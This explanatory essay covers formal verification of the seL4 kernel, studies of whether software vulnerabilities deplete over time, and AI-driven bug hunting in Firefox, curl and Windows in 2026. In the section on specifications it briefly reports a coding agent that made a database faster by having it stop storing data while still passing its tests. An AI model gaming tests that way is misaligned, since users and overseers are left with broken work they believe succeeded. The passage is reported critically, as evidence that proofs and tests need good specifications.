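In 2009 a team in Sydney finished the kind of proof the 1972 panel had wanted, for a microkernel called seL4. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. seL4's size made the proof feasible. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the team's research group, and the original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. Kit, the first kernel whose program was directly verified, had only about 300 lines, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026).

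The team first wrote a specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation should do. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification allows and K the set that the kernel can produce. The team proved that

K ⊆ S

A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof. Any rule that all the behaviours in S obey must therefore also hold for the kernel. The proof implies, for example, that no request from a user's program can crash the kernel, overflow one of its buffers or send it into an endless loop. The proof covers every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas a test covers only some.

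Later proofs showed that a program cannot change data without permission (integrity) or learn about another program's data without permission (confidentiality). Confidentiality needed extra work because K ⊆ S does not guarantee it. If the specification allows two behaviours, a secret could determine which one the kernel follows, and an observer could learn the secret by seeing which one occurs. The team spent about 18 person-months removing such alternatives from the specification and updating the proofs.

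Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, recorded the labour.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code matches the specification | 20.5 |
| Proving an optimised route for messages | 0.4 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proving that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |
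| Modelling how a whole system assigns permissions | 2 |

By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, roughly 50 for each line of the kernel. Nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general tools that other projects could reuse. The kernel and its main proof cost $362 per line of code, and Klein and colleagues estimated that repeating the work on a new kernel would cost $127 per line. They compared this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a lower standard. That comparison is shaky, because one of the team, Heiser (2009), put the cost of such a certification at $87 million in a talk, about ten times what the rule implies for a kernel of this size.

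The same talk reported that testing had found 16 bugs in seL4, while verification found about 460. Of those 460, around 160 were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification.

### Red teams against a helicopter

DARPA tested seL4 in its HACMS programme, using a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers believed Little Bird was immune to cyberattack. In 2013 a red team took control of it and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

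Engineers then rebuilt the software, putting seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and directs the flight computer. They divided the mission computer into two partitions, one for the critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. They also generated the flight computer's low-level code with tools that produced proofs alongside it.

The red team returned at the end of each of three 18-month phases. According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, it had the source code and attended design meetings but could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles, even after DARPA gave it full control of the Linux partition. In February 2017 the team attacked Little Bird in flight with people on board, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the team compromised some subsystems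 but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that attackers might still have interrupted the quadcopter's cameras over Wi-Fi.

These trials are stronger evidence than most because the attackers knew the design, had six weeks for one attempt on Little Bird and had beaten the earlier version. But they do not isolate the effect of the proof, because nobody tested the same partitions on an unverified kernel. Dividing the software probably helped a great deal by itself. The results also come from the programme's sponsor and participants, and the design did not cover threats such as radio jamming.

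The engineers called their method a "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. They replaced the foundations rather than patching them, and on the quadcopter they rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines. The method therefore conflicts less with the 1972 panel than its name suggests.

### What the proof leaves out

Klein and colleagues assume that the hardware works as described, and that the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. Such assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons. When the team first built the verified kernel with CompCert, a compiler that had itself been formally verified, the kernel crashed because the instructions for combining the compiled code into a finished program relied on particular behavior of the team's usual compiler.

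seL4's 2012 confidentiality proof does not cover timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that recover secrets from timing differences caused by instructions the processor runs early. The attacks did not reveal a mistake in the proof, because its model of the machine does not include those differences.

A kernel can also match a specification that is itself wrong. The team found about 150 mistakes in its specification because they caused trouble during the proof, but the proof would not have exposed a mistake that the code reproduced. The proof also does not cover the correctness of programs running on top of the kernel, such as device drivers and file systems, though the kernel limits the damage they can do.

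### Did attackers teach the provers?

Attackers influenced what people decided to prove. The 1972 panel asked for a provable monitor after tiger teams had broken into every system they tried. In 1974 Karger and Schell warned that a trap door in a compiler could add itself to each new version of the compiler and operating system. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, later built one. The US government's highest security rating came to require strict control of the compiler. The blog microkerneldude lists a compromised compiler among the risks that seL4's proof about the compiled program removes.

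Much of the security of Multics and seL4 owed little to attackers. The designers of Multics chose its language and memory protections before Karger and Schell broke in. seL4's proof rules out buffer overflows in the kernel without anyone listing the ways to cause one. Attacks were most useful for exposing what the designers' models had left out, and the lessons came mainly from researchers and hired teams rather than criminals.

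### Cheaper proofs in 2026

seL4's specification took four person-months to write, while the proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. AI models can now do much of the proof work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers had already been searching them, yet Claude found bugs that people had missed for years.

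*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that averages about 1.5 million lines per library, three times the length of all the seL4 proofs in 2014. But length is a poor measure of strength, because machine-written proofs can be long-winded and proving a particular security property usually takes less than proving everything a program should do.

Researchers are also using seL4's hand-written proofs to test AI provers. *PROMISE* (2026) asks a model to prove 223 theorems from the seL4 project and counts a theorem as solved only if Isabelle accepts the whole surrounding body of proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) found that two general reasoning models recognised the setting but misused one of its specialised proof commands. In the paper's own system, a specially trained model proposes each step, and fixed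 rules repair errors. The system discards any line of proof that leads to a counterexample.

As proofs become cheaper, specifications account for more of the remaining difficulty. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

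That property is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by having it stop storing the data, and still passed its tests.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI-written proofs are very good at finding bugs but do not yet establish that a program is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but seL4's 150 specification errors support their argument. People found those errors while struggling with the proof, and if an AI does that work instead, somebody still has to recognise that the specification is wrong. The software that checks proofs can also fail. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean, the language used for lean-zip, has had a bug in the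 core that decides whether a proof is valid, and recommends extra tests for AI-written proofs.

### Who pays for secure design

Developers can make a system secure without years of attacks on a product already in use. People may still need to see an attack before they will pay for strong security, but a demonstration by a friendly attacker was enough for Multics and Little Bird. Honeywell thought Multics was secure enough until two officers broke in, and Boeing's engineers thought the same of Little Bird until a red team took it over.

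Without such a demonstration, demand has been weak. Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that most vendors would say the market was not ready to pay for highly assured software, while customers said that no mainstream vendor had ever offered it. Honeywell stopped developing Multics in the 1980s, and the last machine shut down in 2000. seL4 is used in aerospace and autonomous aircraft, where a break-in could kill someone, but most personal computers and servers still run kernels without such a proof. At $127 a line, verifying a kernel of ten million lines would cost $1.27 billion, even if the cost per line did not rise with size.

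## Whether old programs run out of flaws

Very few programs have a proof like seL4's, so most owners depend on finding flaws and fixing them. If this works, an old program should have fewer and fewer undiscovered flaws, a process called depletion, and discoveries should become rarer. Since 2004, researchers have looked for this decline in the records of operating systems, browsers and web servers.

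### Rescorla's doubts about depletion

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered a program, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected as the date of introduction. This gave him 1,391 flaws with usable dates.

Rescorla looked first at single releases. A release gains no new code after it ships, so under the pool model the number of flaws found in it each quarter should fall exponentially. He fitted an exponential curve and a straight line to the data for four releases. The table gives the straight-line results, where a negative slope means that the number of flaws found fell from one quarter to the next.

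| Release | Flaws | Change in quarterly finds, per quarter | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a slope at least this far from zero if the true rate were constant. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of the four meets that threshold. The exponential curve did no better, and the fitting procedure failed for Windows NT. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws gave a half-life of about two and a half years, but he warned that this overstates depletion, because programs released late in the period were too new for anyone to have found old flaws in them.

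Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, but his data are also consistent with a steep decline. Three of the four slopes are negative, and the FreeBSD slope, if accurate, means that discoveries fell from about five a quarter to about one within three years. With only 39 flaws, chance variation could hide a fall of that size.

A post on Freedom to Tinker argued that if Rescorla was right, nobody can make a product more secure once it has shipped, and patching is "just a treadmill". Its rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code, which would mean 10,000 in a product of 30 million lines. Fixing a few dozen a year would hardly reduce that number.

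### When reporting a flaw does harm

Rescorla then asked whether a researcher who finds a flaw should report it. Publishing a flaw, even with a patch, tells attackers about it, and they break into machines whose owners have not yet updated. Call the cost of those break-ins B. If the researcher stays silent, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. The attacker then does some damage in secret, A, before other people notice and the flaw becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

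p × (A + B) > B

If p is 0.1, A must be more than nine times B. Rescorla thought A was usually smaller than B, since defenders tend to notice secret attacks within weeks, while many machines stay unpatched for months. Without depletion, p is close to zero, because two people searching a vast pool rarely find the same flaw.

If flaws deplete slowly, somebody eventually finds each one, so keeping it secret only postpones the damage. Rescorla valued that delay using standard economic discount rates of 3 to 12 per cent a year. On his exponential model, publishing a flaw is worthwhile only if its discovery by an attacker would cause at least 12 per cent more damage than publication at the 3 per cent rate, or 52 per cent more at the 12 per cent rate. He thought even the lower threshold was unlikely to be met, and recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to faster patching and recovery.

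Rescorla's argument covers routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and he accepted that research into new kinds may be worthwhile. He also left out the pressure that public flaws put on companies to write better software, because he knew of no good data on it. Microsoft's response to the worms suggests that this pressure can be considerable when customers start to leave. Rescorla noted that automatic patching, which is far more common now than in 2004, would reduce B and make publishing flaws more attractive.

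### Fifteen versions of OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the test with better dates. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first, reasoning that if flaws were not running out there, they were probably not running out anywhere. The study covers fifteen versions, from 2.3 in May 1998 to 3.7, and the flaws reported over the seven and a half years to November 2005.

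OpenBSD's developers keep every past version of the code, so Ozment and Schechter could work out when a flaw was introduced. They located the repair, then read back through earlier versions by hand until they found the release that first contained the faulty code. If they were unsure, they chose the earliest possible date. They dated the flaw's discovery to the first public report or the first attempt at a repair, whichever came earlier.

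Of the 140 flaws found, 62 per cent were already present in version 2.3. At least 61 per cent of the lines in version 3.7 were also unchanged since version 2.3, so old code contained most of the flaws mainly because it made up most of the system.

Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, too large a drop to attribute to chance. A standard statistical test gave some evidence of the decline after four years, but the result became significant only after six. Rescorla had followed FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0 for only about three years each, so he could easily have missed a similar decline.

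The decline was slow. Half of the reported original flaws survived at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3. This figure is a minimum because it excludes flaws that nobody had yet found. Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models of discovery, and only one fitted acceptably. According to that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws by the end.

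Ozment and Schechter could not control for effort or skill. Vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or how well, so reports could halve because half as many people were looking. Their data allow a partial check, because they also include flaws in code added after the study began. People found 22 of these flaws up to version 3.0 and 31 from version 3.1 onwards, so they were still searching OpenBSD while reports of the original flaws fell, although they may have shifted their attention to newer parts.

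The counts have other weaknesses. Some outside suppliers fixed several secret flaws in one update, and Ozment and Schechter had to count each such update as one flaw, which may exaggerate depletion. But they also gave OpenBSD no credit for defences such as address randomisation, which do not lower the count. They suggested that the market price of a new flaw would measure security better than a count, because it reflects the labour of finding one, but buyers kept their prices secret.

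### OpenBSD after 22 years, and Firefox after nine

To see whether the trend lasted, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Their paper, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, covers 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox.

Shi and colleagues dated flaws by computer, identifying the release that introduced the lines changed by a repair. Those lines can come from different releases. To repair one OpenBSD flaw, developers deleted a function of 64 lines, of which 63 came from version 6.2 and one from version 4.5, which was more than eight years older. The researchers therefore calculated an earliest and a latest date for each flaw. The two dates matched for only 38 per cent of OpenBSD's flaws and 44 per cent of Firefox's.

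In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time as developers found and fixed flaws in the old code. In OpenBSD it fell in almost every release. But the figure for new code rose and fell without a clear trend, and Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers "do not necessarily produce more secure code". Both teams worked mainly in C and C++, and memory errors remained among their most common flaws. On Android, new code became much safer when programmers switched to a different language.

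The method also makes recent releases look better than they are. By 2020 people had been able to examine the 1998 release for 22 years, but a 2019 release for only about one. Even using the later dates, a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 7.3 years before anyone repaired them, so the newest releases almost certainly contained flaws nobody had counted. The decline in the early years is more reliable because people have had longer to find the flaws in those releases.

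Comparing the two programs is harder still. For each date, Shi and colleagues counted the flaws that were already present but discovered later. The average was about 46 per million lines of code for Firefox and 4 for OpenBSD. The median flaw lasted 308 days in Firefox and 477 in OpenBSD. Firefox has far more users and pays for reports of flaws, so people probably search it harder, which would raise its count and shorten the life of each flaw.

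### Why the number of fixes can stay level

In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) counted changes that fixed vulnerabilities in Mozilla's programs, the Apache web server and Apache Tomcat, which runs Java web applications. They expected fixes to become rarer as the easy flaws ran out. Their findings seem at first to contradict the OpenBSD results.

Mozilla's fixes fell by 93 per cent from a peak in 2007, but its developers were moving to a different system for storing code, and the study followed only the old one. The rate of fixes for the Apache web server was roughly level from 2007, and Tomcat's rose. The time between fixes also did not follow the power law that Neuhaus and Plattner expected from an arms race. They concluded that the supply of easily fixable flaws did not seem to be running out.

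The Tomcat result is based on only 21 flaws, because the developers did not specify in their older reports which change had fixed each flaw. Counting changes also gives some problems too much weight. One Mozilla advisory, which covered many separate memory errors, accounted for 85 changes.

Even with perfect data, a steady rate of fixes would not rule out that old code is running out of flaws. Ozment and Schechter followed a fixed set of flaws, which could only shrink, whereas Neuhaus and Plattner also counted flaws that arrived with new features. In the pool model, the rate of discovery eventually matches the rate at which new flaws arrive. A program that keeps growing can therefore need the same number of repairs every year, and keep exposing its users to new flaws, even as the number of flaws in its old parts steadily falls.

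### The honeymoon after a release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined the first months after a software release. If the easiest flaws are found first, flaws should be found fastest at the start. They tested this on 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and Apache.

They compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the second. The first wait was longer in 62 per cent of releases, and they called the quiet period before the first flaw the honeymoon. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. If reports arrived at random at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer half the time, and the median ratio would be 1.

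In 77 per cent of cases, the first flaw found also affected earlier versions, so people had already missed it at least once. Clark and colleagues infer that early discoveries depend less on the quality of the code than on how well attackers know it. Finding one flaw may teach an attacker where to look for similar ones, produce reusable tools, or attract other attackers. Reused code shortens the honeymoon because attackers have already studied it. The wait for the first flaw, relative to the wait for the second, was almost twice as long when the first flaw was in new code.

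The effect is less general than the paper suggests. It appeared in only 49 per cent of releases from 2004 and 50 per cent of those from 2001. The median ratio also dropped to 1.0 once Clark and colleagues allowed for flaws that were already public when a release shipped. A slow start may also occur because few people use a release in its first weeks, so attackers have little to gain from studying it. Rescorla had seen signs of an early rise in discoveries and suggested that growing use might be the cause.

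Whichever explanation is right, the number of flaws found in a technology's early years is a poor guide to its security. Microsoft compared the 66 flaws found in Windows Vista's first year with the 119 found in Windows XP over the same period, and credited its new development process. But XP was then six years old, and people had found only 28 flaws in its own first year. The number of reported flaws may climb for years without the product getting worse. Anyone judging a new kind of system, such as an AI agent, has to allow for this before treating few reports in the first year as a sign of good design or a later rise as a sign of decline.

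### The argument that flaws are unlimited

Some researchers doubt that programs could ever run out of flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) starts from Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. No procedure can therefore find all the vulnerabilities in all programs, and Spring concludes that undiscovered flaws are "essentially unlimited in practice".

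Turing's result concerns idealised machines with infinite memory, but real computers have finite memory. Spring replies that a program connected to a network can receive endless input. Even an isolated program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more possible states than anyone could check, since the number of states has over eight billion digits.

This shows that nobody can check everything by brute force, but it does not show that a particular program has endless flaws. A single missing length check can put a program into countless bad states, and adding one line removes them all. Rice's theorem also does not prevent people from proving facts about one program, as the seL4 team did. Spring accepts that proof tools work for specific properties of specific systems. His advice to patch quickly and build systems that can survive a break-in is sensible even if the number of flaws is large but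 finite.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, go further and build a program whose flaws have no upper limit. Their Vulnerability Factory is 622 lines of C and starts with 11 deliberate flaws. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module containing five more, with slightly different buffer sizes and other details. After k runs the total is

11 + 5k

which passes any limit if k is large enough. It passes a million, for example, after 199,998 runs.

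An obvious objection is that the modules repeat the same five mistakes. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos answer that each module is a separate component that somebody could repair on its own, so each flaw would get its own number under the rules of the CVE catalogue. That may be correct for cataloguing, but an engineer would delete the part of the program that writes the modules, and no new flaws would appear. The example therefore illustrates how a structural repair that takes a minute can prevent flaws that would otherwise require point fixes forever.

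The proof shows that the set of all flaws in all possible software is infinite. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say that this does not apply to every program, and that people may still be able to find and fix every flaw in a well-engineered one. They point out that attackers use very few flaws. By the end of 2025, the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited had 1,484 entries, less than 0.75 per cent of the more than 200,000 in the public catalogue. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but most flaws probably never cause harm.

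How hard the next flaw is to find matters more to defenders than whether the total is finite. Suppose people find 100/t flaws in a program in year t, so 100 in the first year, 50 in the second and 33 in the third. The total grows without limit, but people find only five flaws in year 20. The model that fitted the OpenBSD data has roughly this shape in its standard form. A total without limit makes the estimate that people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws hard to interpret, but it does not affect the finding that discoveries had slowed.

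### New tools and old flaws

How hard a flaw is to find depends on the tools available. By 2026 OpenSSL, the library that had contained Heartbleed, was among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the team whose AI system found a dozen more flaws there, after fuzzers had spent millions of processor-hours on the code and teams including Google's had audited it for over two decades. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that one was older than OpenSSL and came from the library its developers had built on.

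Before these discoveries, auditors and fuzzers had removed many flaws of the kinds they were good at finding, so an attacker using the same methods would have had a harder time in 2025 than in 2005. But the AI system found flaws they had missed. A falling rate of discovery, like OpenBSD's, is evidence that fewer flaws remain that current methods can find. The rate can jump when better methods arrive, as it did for Firefox in 2026.

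## The AI search for software flaws in 2026

In 2026, AI models searched for flaws in some of the world's most thoroughly tested programs, including Firefox, curl, Linux and Windows. People had been attacking and repairing these programs for more than 20 years. The search was close to a natural experiment on the claim that attacks make software secure, because the programs changed only gradually that year while the search tools improved abruptly. If the earlier attacks and repairs had removed most of the flaws, the new tools should have found few.

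The experiment was not controlled, because developers also put far more effort into searching and at least one project changed what it counted as a vulnerability.

### Firefox

In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* puts the figure at 60 to 70 in February and March 2026 and at 423 in April. Mozilla credits 271 of the April fixes, all in Firefox 150, to Mythos Preview. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 using Mythos, other models and older techniques such as fuzzing.

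Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla's engineers assign the rating when a test crashes in a way that suggests memory corruption, usually without checking how much further an attacker could get, so a high rating does not mean that anyone had a working exploit. Firefox also runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker normally needs at least one more flaw to take over the browser.

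Mozilla published 12 of the reports early, including one on a 15-year-old bug and another on a 20-year-old bug. A third bug, which fuzzers had missed for years, overflowed a 16-bit field when a web page added more than 65,535 rows to a table.

Mozilla's engineers pointed the model at one file at a time, told it that the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. Running the tests filtered out suspected bugs that the model could not reproduce. The engineers also improved this set-up while moving to better models, so the models alone do not explain the total. Fixing the bugs took a lot of work too, with more than 100 people contributing code.

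The logs also recorded failed attacks, which are useful evidence about earlier repairs. Objects in JavaScript, the language of web pages, inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox several times by altering prototypes in Firefox's most privileged process. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nothing could alter them, rather than fixing each case separately. In 2026 the models tried this route many times and failed. A few friendly attacks had led to a structural defence that still worked against a much stronger searcher. This is the process Böhme recommends.

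Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs but was pleased with the trajectory. Its chart of monthly fixes ends in April, so it cannot show whether fixes peaked that month.

### curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with about 176,000 lines of C and more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the first Mythos scan on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. By then, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. The Mythos report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing", but he also noted that bugs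 were getting harder to find because earlier tools had found the easy ones.

On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Aisle, a company that sells AI code audits, ran its system and filed 29 reports within days. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that curl's team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort works for Aisle and presents the result as a six-to-zero win. The comparison does not show how much computing or human effort went into each scan. However, curl's developers judged the reports, and Stenberg had published the other tools' empty results before Aisle had its findings.

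On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's new OSS Scanner reported a more serious flaw, a use-after-free that Stenberg called one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. A malicious server could interrupt an upload, fill the freed memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run code on the user's machine. The same steps also leaked the memory addresses an attacker needs to defeat address randomisation. The attack required an upload of roughly the right size and a particular pattern of memory use, so a crash was much more likely than a takeover. The tools that reported nothing in August had missed the flaw, unless it had entered curl within the previous three weeks.

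In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 more reports. The curl team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The last report was completely wrong, since its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

An empty list therefore meant that one tool, used in one way, could find no more flaws. Aisle's system found more the next day, and Anthropic's own scanner found more within a month.

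Severity seems to have fallen as well. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says new findings "tend to be less serious", and nearly all of those described here were of low severity. One would expect this if people had already removed the flaws that were both dangerous and easy to find. The September flaw shows that a serious one can still turn up after a long run of trivial ones.

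Part of the apparent improvement comes from stricter grading. During 2026 curl's team set a stricter threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, because AI tools kept finding strange combinations of options that no real application would use. In the November batch, 36 of the 45 vulnerability reports (80 per cent) turned out to be ordinary bugs. At the rate from earlier in the year, about 43 per cent, there would have been 19. Stricter grading could explain the difference, and so could a scanner that reports too many ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. The figures do not show how much each contributed.

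By mid-November, curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In May, the project had counted 188 in its whole history. Stenberg attributes only 14 of the 81 (17 per cent) to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Google estimates the share at 70 per cent for severe flaws in code written in unsafe languages. The two figures are compatible because most of curl's flaws were minor, and the September use-after-free was a memory error.

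### Linux and Windows

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg's August post, saying he was seeing the same thing from Aisle in Linux. Stenberg's October slides name three flaws found in the Linux kernel that spring (Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia) and list the kernel among 28 open-source projects overloaded with security reports.

Microsoft's monthly updates give a longer series of counts. CyberScoop (2026) counted 83 fixes in March, an ordinary month. Rapid7 (2026) counted 200 in June, and Cisco Talos (2026) counted 973 in September. In October the count reached a record 1,413 (Kovacs, 2026), more than in all of 2020, previously the record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It then fell to nearly 1,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). By then Microsoft had shipped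 more than 5,100 fixes in 2026, and it credited AI with helping to find and repair so many.

| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Flaws attackers were already using | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 83 | 0 | CyberScoop |
| June | 200 | 0 | Rapid7 |
| September | 973 | 2 | Cisco Talos |
| October | 1,413 | 1 | Kovacs, Krebs |
| November | 1,093 | 1 | Krebs |

The counts depend on which flaws people include. Rapid7's figure for June leaves out 360 browser flaws that Microsoft had patched separately. For August, Schneier gives a total of about 620, while Cyber Security News (2026) gives 394. These differences are too small to change the upward trend.

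The November fall is weak evidence of a peak because it covers only one month, and November's total was still higher than September's. The number of fixes also depends on how much repair work Microsoft can finish, so it could fall while the number of known flaws rises.

### Project Glasswing and the cost of repair

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let the owners of important software use Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own products. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

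Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos estimated that 6,202 of its findings in them were of high or critical severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, reviewed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and agreed with the severity estimate for 1,094. Six weeks into the effort, Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' developers, who had fixed 75. Some developers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

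The gap between findings and fixes widened over the following months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in early September, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 2 November, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 recorded fixes in about two months.

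Dividing 217 by 37,966 understates the repair rate, because most of the findings were unchecked candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that people had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Developers could repair only the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had told them about, and the ledger showed fixes for about 4 per cent of those. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own software. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws, or 12 per cent. Part of that increase is probably due to delayed record-keeping, and about seven in eight of the flaws still had no confirmed repair.

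Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, set out the costs behind this backlog. If a scan produces N candidate flaws and a fraction π of them are real, the cost of each real one is

(cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) / (N × π)

AI makes scanning for flaws very cheap, so most of the cost comes from checking the findings. In an example from the company Contrast Security, quoted in Stenberg's October slides, scanning an application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them took 1,780 hours of an engineer's time and cost about $128,000. If one finding in nine were a real vulnerability, as in curl's November batch, each vulnerability would cost about $324, including 80 cents for the scan. These figures exclude the cost of writing, testing and releasing the repairs.

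In Stenberg's experience, developers spend hours or days working out whether a report describes a vulnerability, and the repair is usually quick after that. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also calls human checking the bottleneck. The company's response, OSS Scanner, sends findings straight to projects that ask for them. Reports go out faster, but much of the checking moves from Anthropic to the projects' volunteers.

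Companies with paid staff cope better. Mozilla repaired its flaws within weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In May it reported that business customers had used its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and explained that they were repairing their own code. The bottleneck is therefore worst in open-source projects maintained by volunteers, which much commercial software depends on.

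### Forecasts of a peak

Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, predicted on 14 September that the number of flaws found would keep rising as AI models improved, then fall "as they run out of vulnerabilities to find". He did not say how high the peak would be or when it would come. Stenberg expects the load of reports to increase but thinks they will probably slow down eventually.

The model of a pool of flaws, dU/dt = n − rU, shows what such a peak could look like. In the base case, the program gains 50 flaws a year and the pool has settled at 500. If a new tool suddenly raises the discovery rate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, finds jump from 50 to 500 a year and then decline as the pool shrinks. In the last column, the program also starts gaining flaws twice as fast, for example because developers use AI to write more code.

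| Time after the new tool arrives | Finds per year, 50 new flaws a year | Finds per year, 100 new flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 500 | 500 |
| 1 year | 216 | 247 |
| 3 years | 72 | 120 |
| Eventually | 50 | 100 |

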